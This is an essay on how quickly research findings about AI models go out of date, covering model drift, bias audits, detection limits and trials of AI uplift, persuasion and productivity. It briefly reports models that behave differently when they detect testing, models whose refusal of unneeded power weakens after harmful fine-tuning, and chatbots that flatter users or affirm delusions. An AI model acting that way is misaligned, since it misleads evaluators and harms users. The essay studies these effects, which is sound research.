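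The British government opened its "Growing up in the online world" consultation on 2 March 2026. In the UK government's *Growing up in the online world*, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, promised to "follow all the evidence" and to act "within months, not years". Parallel Parliament's *"Growing up in the Online World" Consultation* (2026) records a statement in which the government sought powers to introduce "evidence-based measures" without waiting for a new act of Parliament. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) also describes plans to try out bans, overnight curfews and daily time limits with teenagers aged 13 to 17.

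On 15 June, less than three weeks after the consultation closed, the government announced a social media ban for under-16s, modelled on Australia's. *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026) gives most prominence to the grounds that nine in ten parents support the ban, that technology companies have failed to protect children, and that children should have their childhood back. *UK under-16 social media ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that child-safety charities had warned that a blanket ban could backfire.

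Public support is a legitimate reason for a policy, as Lunn would point out, but it isn't evidence that the policy will improve mental health. The nine-in-ten figure is also less reliable than it seems. The UK government's *Parental support for a social media minimum age of 16* (2026) describes a consultation that any member of the public could answer, so parents with strong views were probably more likely to take part.

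### What the first results can and can't settle

The first results from Australia's social media ban cover use of the platforms but not mental health. A study of 408 adolescents compared their habits before the ban and three months after it began. More than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Only about two-thirds had encountered any age check, and often they only had to state their age. Between 15% and 19% said they had used a fake account.

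The Australian government's figures are similar. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share using social media fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?*, a report by 정 and 신 for the South Korean broadcaster SBS. Among parents whose children used social media, the proportion who didn't know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. This may be a harm of the ban, because parents can't help with a problem they don't know about. The regulator blamed the platforms' weak age checks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Most Australian Teens Still on Social Media Three Months After Under-16 Ban* (2026).

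Three months is a short time to change a habit, and better enforcement could produce better results. The Australian government compared the ban to a minimum drinking age (iTnews, *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*, 2026). The comparison is fair about compliance, because a drinking age can be worthwhile even if some teenagers still drink. But it assumes that the harm of social media is as well established as that of alcohol.

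The ban can improve mental health by reducing use only if teenagers do use less and benefit from it. If the chances of these were 40% and 50%, the ban would have a 20% chance of working. With B at 10, the threshold is 9% if H is 1 and 33% if H is 5, so a 20% chance would justify the ban in the first case but not the second. Two governments could therefore agree about all the evidence and still make opposite decisions, because one gives more weight to teenagers' freedom, privacy and friendships.

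Waiting looks attractive on these numbers. If the law is meant to last 20 years, a three-year research programme would lose about 15% of its benefit. Acting at once would be better than waiting for a conclusive study only if the probability of success were above 0.40 with H at 1, or 0.77 with H at 5. Parents of a 13-year-old may reasonably object to this calculation, because their child would lose the whole benefit during the wait.

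The research might not be conclusive, either. Suppose giving up social media improves a teenager's mental health by d = 0.2. If only the 4.4% of Australian children who stopped using it benefited, the average improvement would be about d = 0.009, and a study would need roughly 200,000 children in each group to detect it with 80% power. Finding no improvement in Australia would therefore not show that social media is harmless.

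Randomised trials have a different weakness. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) warn in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that trials rely on assumptions that can easily fail when the question is how social media affects a whole society. For example, a girl who gives up social media alone may miss her friends' plans, but she may not if her whole class gives it up too. Trials that assign entire schools or towns, rather than individuals, would come closer to testing a ban.

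Rules about particular features may be easier to test. In October 2026 Australia's lower house passed a bill that would make platforms protect children from features such as infinite scrolling and visible like counts. These rules would leave teenagers in touch with their friends, so H is probably lower than for a ban. A platform could switch off infinite scrolling for a random half of its young users and compare the two groups, though like counts might need a trial that assigns whole groups of friends together.

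The British ban is expected to start in spring 2027. Within twelve months of that, Ofcom, the regulator, will publish research on how children get around it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom publishes assessment of age assurance methods*. That research should show how well the age checks work, but not whether teenagers are better off. To find out whether they are, the government would need to measure their mental health before the ban begins and, if possible, introduce the ban area by area in random order. It should also decide beforehand which results would lead it to change or withdraw the ban.

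## Which criteria fail when the subject is an AI model

Since July 2023, employers in New York City who use AI tools in hiring have had to commission an independent bias audit of those tools. Each audit serves as evidence for up to a year. Such an audit is behavioural research on an AI model, because the auditor gives the model a situation, records its response and looks for a pattern, much as a psychologist does with a participant. Unlike most human participants, however, a model may be withdrawn, or changed so much that it is effectively a different subject, before the findings are published. Each of the criteria for readiness then fails in a different way.

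### How researchers test a model's behaviour

A language model is a program that generates text in reply to a prompt. Researchers usually reach it through an API, which lets their own software send prompts to a company's servers and save the replies. In each request, they specify a model, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. A model's word selection is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Researchers therefore send it many times and look at the averages. To find out what affects the answers, they change only one detail of the prompt.

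Researchers have to turn a model's answers into numbers, and *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) uses three ways of doing this. If the prompt allows only "yes" or "no", a program can count the answers. If the model can answer freely, a person reads some of the transcripts and lists codes, such as "apologises" or "offers an alternative". Other AI models then apply the codes to every transcript, and a person checks a sample. If the model is doing a task, such as editing software, the researcher records what it changed and compares that with the model's own report.

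One of Parikh's tests gives 45 models 20 choices with no right answer, such as whether to call a cat Luna or Willow. Each model gets every question in neutral wording and then with a tag that invites agreement, as in "Luna is the better choice, right?" The effect of the tag is the difference in how often the model agrees. Testing one model costs a few dollars at most, less than repeating a trial with people, so a researcher can give dozens of models the same questions and do it again after every release.

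### Version drift and product drift

A model release is when a developer publishes a new or changed AI model. The old model may stay available for a while, but it can still change. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes two kinds of change. Version drift occurs when a company changes how it serves a model but keeps the name, for example by introducing a new safety filter or new default settings. Product drift occurs when the company replaces, redirects or retires the model behind a name.

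Anthropic's redeployment of Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 is an example of version drift. The company added a safety filter but kept the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is an example of product drift. Google announced the change in its changelog, but nothing in the replies showed it.

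Researchers can reduce the risk of product drift by requesting a fixed version of a model, where the developer offers one, but this doesn't prevent version drift. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a Claude model whose weights and configuration Anthropic promises not to update. In June the model reasoned before answering in 59% of cases. In a later attempt to restore the same conditions, it reasoned first every time.

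### The founder audit

Facchini wanted to know how long an audit stays accurate. He prompted models to act as a venture capitalist, read a short pitch for a language-learning tool, and decide whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The 36 names signalled gender and one of six origins. The six universities were Harvard, Oxford, Tsinghua and a less prestigious university in each of the same three countries. Each model judged all 216 resulting profiles 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per model.

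The first round, in September 2025, covered four models, from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. A second round in September 2026 covered those companies' newer models and one from Anthropic, and a third in October 2026 added five more pitches. The three rounds totalled 248,400 calls.

By the second round, Google and Mistral had retired their original models, and the platform Facchini had used to access DeepSeek's model no longer offered it. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name. It still offered more money to founders from elite universities, but the standardised difference had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37, and the premium from about 17,000 euros to about 13,000. The prompts in the two rounds were identical, so their wording can't explain the drop.

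The drop is statistically significant if each call counts as one observation, but not if each of the 36 founder names does. The test by name better indicates how the model would treat founders with other names, but it is much less sensitive. Based on Facchini's figures, it would detect a real change of 0.10 only about a third of the time, so it can't show that the premium stayed the same.

The evidence that the overall pattern changed is better. Facchini measured nine effects, including those of gender, origin and the university's country. Taken together, they differed between the two years even on the stricter test (p = 0.005). One change was that a premium of 0.30 for French names disappeared, but no single change was significant on that test after correcting for the number of effects.

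The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs with the original pitch, across ten models from five companies. In the tests with all six pitches, it was positive in 35 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. Its size varied much more than its direction, as the comparison between the original models and their successors shows.

| Developer | Elite premium, original model in 2025 | Elite premium, successor in September 2026 |
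|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | d = 0.47 (16,950 euros) | d = 0.34 (24,987 euros) |
| Google | d = 0.42 (32,141 euros) | d = 0.41 (21,051 euros) |
| DeepSeek | d = 0.24 (31,421 euros) | d = 0.77 (75,055 euros) |
| Mistral | d = 0.23 (24,084 euros) | d = 0.51 (19,691 euros) |

The two measures of size can change in opposite directions. Mistral's premium more than doubled in standard deviations but fell slightly in euros, because the new model's offers varied much less, with a standard deviation of 39,000 euros instead of 106,000. The fall in euros was small enough to be due to chance, but a regulator who looked only at d would think the bias had become far worse.

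DeepSeek's premium for elite founders also shifted from the amounts given towards the decision to fund. The original model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave funded elite founders about 30,000 euros more than other funded founders. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often, but gave them only about 9,000 euros more. An audit of only the amounts given to funded founders would have shown an improvement.

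The study is better at showing that results changed than at explaining why. For Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, the comparison can't separate the effect of a new model from that of a year's delay. Facchini tested OpenAI's two models on the same day, but the difference in their elite premiums is not significant after correction. There is also no record of which model produced the September 2025 replies. Facchini developed the theory behind the study after seeing the first two rounds of data.

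### Replication when nobody can call the model

SCORE's researchers could look for new participants years after the original study, but nobody can collect new answers from a model after its developer has shut it down. Three of the four models Facchini originally tested became unavailable within a year, at least through the original route, and OpenAI plans to shut down the fourth in January 2027.

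Researchers can test the successor instead, but that tests a different claim. If the successor shows no premium, the finding about the original model may still have been correct, just as a study about President Obama could be correct even if repeating it with a different president gave another result.

If the original model is no longer available, others can still check the study in two ways. Anyone can reanalyse the original replies if the researchers saved them with the exact prompts, but this can't show whether the model would give the same answers again. Researchers can also try to replicate a general claim, such as that language models favour founders from elite universities, on whatever models are available. That is a reasonable substitute only if the original claim was general and the study tested several models, because a study of one model supports a claim only about that model.

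Full replication remains possible for anyone who has a copy of the model's weights and runs it under fixed settings. Public weights help less if somebody else runs the model. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined 40 models that were supposed to be frozen, several of them with public weights, and found that only eight gave answers of stable length over time. The answers of one early open model, ChatGLM-6B, got about 23% shorter each month. The other 32 models did not necessarily all change, because the definition of "stable" was strict enough to exclude some models whose trend could have been chance.

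A finding about an AI model can fail to replicate even when the study is repeated soon afterwards. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) studied AI agents that adapt to the preferences of an evaluator, in this case a date-stamped version of GPT-4o. The effect was strong in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper describes an unannounced update to the model as the only plausible explanation, but a fault in how the software read the replies might also produce exactly zero every time. With eight runs in each month, the study can establish that the results differed, but it can't identify the cause from only two dates.

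### Effect sizes under an unchanged name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early demonstration that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. In March 2023, GPT-4 could tell whether a number was prime 84% of the time. By June its accuracy had fallen to 51%, partly because it had become less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step. Over the same period, the older GPT-3.5 became much better at the task.

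*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger reversal. The study used 14 opening messages about subjects such as conspiracy theories and signs of mania. A second AI model played a trusting user and kept each conversation going for 20 turns. GPT-5 then graded the replies for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

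Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results with those of an August test that used the same model name and the same 14 messages. In August, the GPT-5 chat model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October, helpful behaviour was more common by about 2.6 to 1, according to the human graders. An official who relied on the August result in October would have been wrong about which kind was more common.

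Kirgis and colleagues tested gpt-5-chat-latest, a name that OpenAI says points to whichever version ChatGPT is currently using. The reversal is therefore probably product drift, and it doesn't show that a fixed version would have changed as much. Their results for the corresponding ChatGPT-4o name stayed roughly the same over the same two months, so they go too far in concluding that testing models for safety and policy purposes is "practically for naught".

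Facchini also found some stability. Of the five models that kept the same name between September and October 2026, three, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, showed no change that survived correction. GPT-4.1's premium was 0.37 in September and 0.38 in October. Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 0.71 to 0.88, a robust change on the stricter test. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also varied from 0.27 to 0.42 within the September run, so the model may just be erratic.

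A model's performance can also change suddenly. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) gave GPT models the same scientific prediction task over 18 months and found that accuracy shifted sharply within one day, after OpenAI changed the model it was serving. If a model scores 80% in January and 60% in December, its score in June may not have been close to 70%.

An estimate of an effect's size applies to the date and settings of the test. Policymakers can use it later if a recent repeat gives a similar result and was sensitive enough to detect a change that would matter. The grading must also stay the same. If an AI model grades the answers and its developer updates it, the scores can change even though the model under test hasn't. Human graders may also become stricter, as the title of *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* suggests. Researchers can guard against both problems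 by saving the old replies and grading them again alongside the new ones.

### How small a change a test can detect

A finding of no change means little if the test could have missed a large change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) built a test with a stated detection limit. The test covered three behaviours, including whether a model turns down power or resources it doesn't need for its task.

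Kaplan first tested the same model twice, when the true difference is zero, to see how much the results varied by chance. Kaplan then deliberately changed two small open models by training them on medical advice with a known share of harmful answers. This showed whether the test could detect a real change.

The smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 times the standard error. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, this was about 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and the behaviour. For a shorter test of harmful requests, with 35 questions in one wording each, it was 11 to 23 points. A regulator who cares about a five-point rise in compliance with harmful requests would therefore learn very little if that test detected no rise.

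Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. If 30 questions are enough to detect a change of 8 points, detecting a change of 4 points takes about 120. Asking the same 30 questions thousands of times is a poor substitute, because the answers to one question tend to resemble each other. A better grader wouldn't help much either, since most of the noise came from the models' own randomness.

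Rare behaviour is especially hard to track. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misbehaviour rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Yet a difference that small can matter when a model gives millions of answers a day.

A useful report of "no change" states how large a change could have gone unnoticed. Facchini's data, for instance, rule out a change of 0.20 in GPT-4.1's elite premium over the year, but not a change of 0.10. Whether that is precise enough depends on the decision. Kaplan didn't test closed models or their developers' updates to them, so nobody yet knows how well this particular test would detect such updates. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system that checks models continuously and logs when their answers shift, which could at least show when a fuller test is due.

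### Transfer to the next model

The prediction interval for a new city assumes that the city resembles those already studied. There is no similar basis for predicting the next AI model, because developers build new models with new data and methods, and may set out to change the behaviour that a study criticised. In the ordinary chat interface, Kirgis and colleagues found about a third as much harmful behaviour in ChatGPT-5 as in ChatGPT-4o. They think the improvement reflects decisions by the company, which released the newer model after a period of public criticism.

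The elite premium in Facchini's results kept its direction in all four successors, but this does little to justify more confidence. Even if those four were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 40%. The four are also not independent tests, because they come from companies that may train their models on similar data.

Other behaviours have reversed between earlier and later models. In Parikh's study, early GPT models agreed 4 percentage points more often when the user added "right?", while later ones agreed 28 points less often. The effect went from +7 to −32 points in Anthropic's models and from +16 to −11 in Alibaba's Qwen models. An official who knew only the early results would have wrongly expected the newest models to agree more often when pressed to.

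A trend across releases is one of two better grounds for predicting what a new model will do. Two models that came out during Parikh's study fitted the existing trend for the "right?" tag, which is encouraging, though two is a small number. Trends can also change direction. When Parikh asked models to pick a word, later releases in several families gave more conventional answers, but the latest flagship models partly reversed this.

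The other reason to expect a finding to hold for new models is that they share its cause with the old ones. Facchini suggests that language models learn to favour elite founders from data about past investors, who usually rewarded an elite education. If that is right, the premium should persist until a developer changes the data or trains the model to ignore universities. Facchini didn't test this explanation, which would predict the direction of the premium much better than its size.

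Neither ground makes it safe to skip testing the new model before a high-stakes use, but both can help decide what to test for. After Facchini's audit, it would be sensible to check any new investment model for an elite premium in both its funding decisions and the amounts.

A finding may not even transfer between two settings of the same model. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it turned down unnecessary power and resources about as often as a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it did so 30 percentage points less often. A company that switched off reasoning to save money would lose the protection seen in the safety test. Kirgis and colleagues likewise found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from ChatGPT-4o through the API as through the chat interface. Most researchers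 test through the API, although the chat interface is what most users see.

Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so a test result may not hold in ordinary use even if nothing else changes. The safest evidence comes from testing the model, settings and interface that people will use, with prompts that resemble real requests. Such tests show how the model behaves, but it takes trials with human participants to show whether that behaviour helps or harms users.

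### Pooling old and new models

A meta-analysis usually becomes more precise as studies accumulate, but when the studies cover successive AI models, it can produce a precise average that describes none of them. Suppose that, of ten equally large studies, eight find that adding "right?" raises agreement by 4 points in an early GPT model, and two find that it lowers agreement by 28 points in a recent one. The average is −2.4 points, which suggests that the tag hardly matters, even though it has a large effect on the model people now use. The older model dominates the average because researchers have had more time to study it.

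Pooling is even less informative if the effect has changed form between models. Averaging DeepSeek's two models gives a gap of 20 percentage points in funding decisions and about 20,000 euros in the amounts given to funded founders, a pattern that neither model showed.

A single score for many behaviours can hide a change in the same way. In a preliminary run of Kaplan's test, harmful training lowered the overall score for seven behaviours by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the score for turning down unnecessary power and resources fell by about 18 points. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* found something similar without deliberate training, when one component of a model's bias halved while another stayed exactly the same.

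Researchers can still reasonably pool repeated tests of one model if the tests used the same settings and a check sensitive enough to detect a change between them found none. They can also combine different models tested at about the same time to describe what was on the market, provided they report the spread. In October 2026 the elite premium averaged 0.49 across Facchini's six models and six pitches, but it ranged from 0.17 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.72 for Claude Fable 5.1. A fund that uses one of these models should use that model's figure rather than the average. When studies span several years, the analysis should include each model's release date so that averaging doesn't hide a trend.

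## Which criteria fail when the subject is people using AI models

A trial of an AI tutor studies pupils as well as a model. Next year's pupils will probably be much like this year's, but by then the tutor may run on a different model. An official who wants to rely on the trial therefore needs to know how much of the result came from the pupils and how much from the model.

A simple trial can't separate the effect of having a patient tutor from the effect of the particular model. In an invented example, pupils with an AI tutor score five points higher than pupils without it. They may have done better because they practised more, as they might with any patient tutor, or because this model explained fractions unusually well. Its successor would probably also get pupils to practise more, but it might not explain fractions as well. To find out what caused the improvement, researchers would need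 a third group of pupils who use a different model, or the same model with one of its abilities restricted.

### How old the evidence is when it appears

Developers have often released a newer model by the time a study of the older one appears. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) examined 40 empirical studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026 and calculated how long the newest model in each had been available when the study appeared. The median was 281 days overall, 395 days for the 25 journal articles, and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the tested model families already had a successor, and only three studies clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor.

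Most of the 40 studies gave models exam questions or other tasks, which takes little time. Three of the journal articles studied students using AI tutors or assistants, and the newest models in those articles were about 519, 634 and 758 days old. Three articles are too few to establish that research with people is slower, but it very likely is, since researchers have to recruit participants and often follow them for a whole term.

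Iacono chose the 40 studies for variety rather than at random, so these figures don't describe the field as a whole. No second person checked the coding. The paper took two days, and an AI model helped find studies, reconcile dates and draft the text. Iacono published the coding for every study, so others can correct it.

Old evidence can still apply, for example when a hospital still uses the model that a two-year-old study tested. Iacono therefore distinguishes the age of a model from claim currency, which is how far a conclusion is still supported after the system it was drawn from has changed. The claim that AI tutors raise scores needs new evidence as the tutors change, even though it will still be true that students using a particular model in 2024 scored higher.

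The delay is a much bigger problem for a finding that must pass a series of tests. If each of the five steps from level 4 to level 8 of the Evidence Readiness Levels took six months, a finding would need two and a half years to pass them all. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and at least five successors by July 2026. At that rate, more than a dozen newer models would appear in that time. Some of the work would still be useful, such as what teachers said about why pupils fall behind, but the estimates of the tutor's effect would be for a model that few schools still used.

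### Novices in a biology laboratory

Governments worry that AI could help untrained people do dangerous biological work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked without guidance for eight weeks in summer 2025 on tasks that together represented a difficult procedure.

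Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have either cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. The result therefore doesn't prove that AI doesn't help novices. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With so few successes, it had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take roughly 320 people in each group.

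Other results leaned towards a modest benefit. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and probably got further through the steps of each. In an analysis the researchers designed after seeing the low completion rates, AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

A biosecurity official can still use the trial as evidence that mid-2025 models probably didn't triple a novice's chances of success on a typical task. The trial also shows that high scores on biology tests can overstate how much a model helps a beginner, who may not notice a wrong answer. The 6.6% success rate without AI depends on the people and the tasks but doesn't depend on any model, so it should remain a useful comparison for later trials, although it is imprecise because it is based on only five successes.

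The trial provides much less evidence about newer models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. Nobody could repeat it exactly, because the treatment changed when participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last few weeks. The models also ran without the safety classifiers that are meant to block dangerous requests, so the results may not apply to a public version that has them. If a new trial with current models found a success rate of 20%, the improvement might come from the models or from novices who had become better at using them. Giving one group a 2025 model would help to separate these explanations, if a suitable model were still available.

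### Programmers who don't want to work without AI

AI companies increasingly use AI to write software, so governments that want to predict how fast AI will advance need to know how much it speeds up programmers. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI.

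The programmers studied by Becker and colleagues took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had also predicted large savings. The researchers cautioned that future models might speed up programmers in exactly the same setting.

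A follow-up trial began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reports that the ten returning programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR believes the true savings were probably larger than these estimates.

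The reason is that people had changed as well as the tools. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One never finished any of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken.

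An invented example shows how much a trial can understate the time AI saves when participants withhold tasks. AI saves a programmer 10% of the time on half of her tasks and 50% on the other half, for an average of 30% if the tasks are equally long. If she withholds half of the tasks with the 50% saving, the trial finds an average saving of about 23%. A better model then raises the saving from 50% to 80%, and she withholds all the tasks in that group. The true average rises to 45%, but the trial finds only 10%.

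METR is therefore redesigning the study. Researchers could assign fixed tasks, so that nobody can withhold the best ones, but the tasks would be less like the programmers' own work. They could also randomise programmers instead of tasks, but this would put off even more of the people who rely on AI and make the trial less able to detect an effect. Shorter trials with better pay might persuade more people to follow the rules.

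Asking people how much AI helps them is cheaper than running a trial, but the first trial is a good reason to distrust their answers. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026 and had raised it by 30% in March 2025. At that earlier date, programmers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI while believing they were faster. The two groups did different work, and value isn't the same as speed, so both findings could be right. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

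For a policymaker, the 19% slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The overconfidence may last longer, because it concerns how people judge their own work. That is only a reasonable guess, since the evidence comes from 16 people using tools that were new to many of them.

### Persuasion by older and newer models

If AI can persuade people better than campaigners can, election regulators may have to act before the next vote. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 online conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a written chat. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

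AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points compared with the control group. They beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to AI raised donations by 21p on average, compared with 7p for canvassers with fundraising experience.

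This reverses results with older systems. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis in which AI was no more persuasive than people on average, and a 2021 system that could not match professional debaters. The studies differed in much more than the model, so they can't show how much of the change is due to better AI. But a regulator who concluded in 2023 that AI couldn't out-persuade people would have been relying on a claim that didn't hold for long.

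The explanation for AI's success seems to have lasted better. A 2025 study by Hackenburg's team had found that giving people information was the most effective strategy, and that conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive. The new research tested this by making the models write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models' advantage over debaters who had practised against the AI disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

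This is the kind of extra group that the AI tutor trial lacked. It shows that the advantage depends on how much the models write and how fast, which a regulator could in principle limit. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of the factual claims, because the restriction changed both length and speed. All the models in the opinion experiments were also told to persuade by giving information, since that had worked before, so the new study couldn't show whether another strategy would now work better.

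When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A campaign that reaches voters the night before an election could therefore matter far more than one that reaches them months earlier.

Researchers can measure lasting effects only for older models. To learn whether a conversation still affects people ten months later, they have to wait ten months, and by then the model is at least ten months old. When a model is new, they can measure only its immediate effects.

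The study would have other limits even with a newer model. The participants were paid volunteers who chatted with strangers for a median of 14 minutes, and most voters won't give a campaign that much attention. A friend or a family doctor might also be far more persuasive than a debating champion.

### Why a null result expires sooner

As long as models are improving, a finding that they can't do something goes out of date faster than a finding that they can. If later models help people at least as much as earlier ones, an effect proven with one model is a minimum for later models, but a null result doesn't limit how much later models might help.

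Suppose an official reads a trial and concludes there is a 10% chance that today's models at least double a novice's success rate. Suppose also that, as long as no model has done so, each major release has a 10% chance of being the first. After three releases, the probability that some model does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. After five it is 47%. If the official's threshold for acting is 33%, doing nothing is right at first but wrong after the third release, even though nobody has published new evidence. If the official had started out 90% sure, new releases would only have raised that probability.

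The estimated size of a positive effect still goes out of date. If a 2025 model raised test scores by five points and its successor raises them by eight, a ministry that uses the old figure may wrongly reject an AI tutor that would pay for itself.

The argument fails if a developer deliberately makes a model less helpful for some purpose, for instance by adding a filter that blocks questions about dangerous biology. A positive finding about the unfiltered model would overstate the risk from the filtered one, though it would still apply to anyone who could get round the filter.

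A null result could last for years if something other than the model is holding people back. If novices in a laboratory fail because their hands are clumsy, for example, a model that gives better written advice may not help them. The biology trial offers some sign of this, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the models gave many wrong answers on one of the tasks, and a better model could correct those. Researchers have better grounds for expecting a null result to last if they know what caused it and have reason to think that new models won't remove the cause.

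Positive results can also weaken when people change how they respond to AI models or how they use them. Voters might learn to discount arguments they suspect came from AI, although Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't made them less persuasive so far. If both sides in an election use equally persuasive models, much of the effect may cancel out, however strong each model is.

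### Users become harder to please

Many trials ask people whether an AI model's answers were good, but people's standards can rise while the model stays the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* shows this with about 1.26 million votes from the website Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. Visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and choose the better answer, vote for a tie, or vote that both are bad. The study uses votes on pairs of models whose versions were supposed to be fixed.

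Over the whole period, 17.1% of these votes were "both are bad". For the same pair of models, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The arrival of fussier voters doesn't fully explain the rise, because among voters who were active for at least a month, the same person's share rose by 1.90 points a month. People who joined later were also harsher from their first vote.

Some of the supposedly fixed models may have changed slightly, but the share still rose by 1.16 points a month for pairs whose answer length stayed stable. It also rose for easy prompts in English, so harder questions can't be the whole explanation.

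People's preferences between the two answers were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change on average, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. A health service that surveyed patients a year apart about an unchanged chatbot might therefore see lower ratings and wrongly conclude that the chatbot had got worse. If it asked patients to compare the chatbot's answers with a fixed set of alternatives, the result would probably change less.

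The most natural explanation is that people had got used to better AI, but the data can't confirm it because nobody recorded which other models the voters had used. The study also identified voters by network address, which several people may share. These voters enjoy comparing chatbots, and patients or pensioners might raise their standards more slowly. The data end in August 2024, so the rise in standards may since have slowed or stopped.

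### Which findings last

Iacono suggests sorting findings by type. Success rates, rankings and statements that AI "can" or "cannot" do something are likely to become outdated soon after a major release. Explanations of why something happens vary in how long they hold, since the same kind of error may persist after the score has changed. Effects on people and institutions, such as trust or how an office organises its work, often change more slowly. The table applies this idea to the trials.

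| Finding | What could make it out of date | How long it may last |
|---|---|---|
| Novices completed the core laboratory tasks no more often with AI | A more capable model, or more skilful users | Probably not long |
| Experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI | Better tools and more practice | It is already doubtful |
| Programmers overestimated how much time AI saved them | Experience, or feedback on their real speed | Perhaps years, but it comes from one small trial |
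| AI persuaded people better than expert debaters did | Restrictions on the models, or more sceptical voters | Probably as long as models keep improving |
| AI lost its advantage when it wrote as briefly and slowly as a person | A model that persuades well with few words | Longer than the exact scores |
| Most of the change in opinion faded within ten months | Repeated conversations with AI | Probably years |

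The division is plausible but poorly tested. Iacono proposes it but hasn't checked whether different reviewers would sort findings the same way, or whether the supposedly durable findings hold up in a new test. The best support for it here is the link between persuasion and the amount of information. Two studies found that link using different models, but the same team led both.

Facts about people can also change quickly. Programmers' willingness to work without AI changed enough within a year to spoil a trial, and the standards of Chatbot Arena's voters rose month by month. By contrast, a ranking of two fixed models can stay valid for a long time, and usually becomes outdated because a third model enters the market.

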